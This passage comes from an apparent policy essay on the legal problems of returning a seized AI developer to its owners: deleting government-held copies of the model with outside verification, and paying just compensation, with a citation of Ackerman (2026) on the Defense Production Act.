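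Returning an AI developer would also raise a problem that did not exist at a shell plant, because the government could keep a copy of the model. The Defense Department would have the strongest motive to keep one, but a civilian agency might be tempted too. The seizure law would need to specify which copies the government had to delete and let someone outside the operating agency verify the deletion.

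Finally, the owners would want the just compensation that the Constitution requires when the government takes private property. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take AI companies and pay their owners nothing, but that act no longer authorizes seizure. A frontier developer that had lost its best researchers and many of its customers in a month could claim billions. The government would owe less if the agency running the firm had persuaded more researchers and customers to stay.
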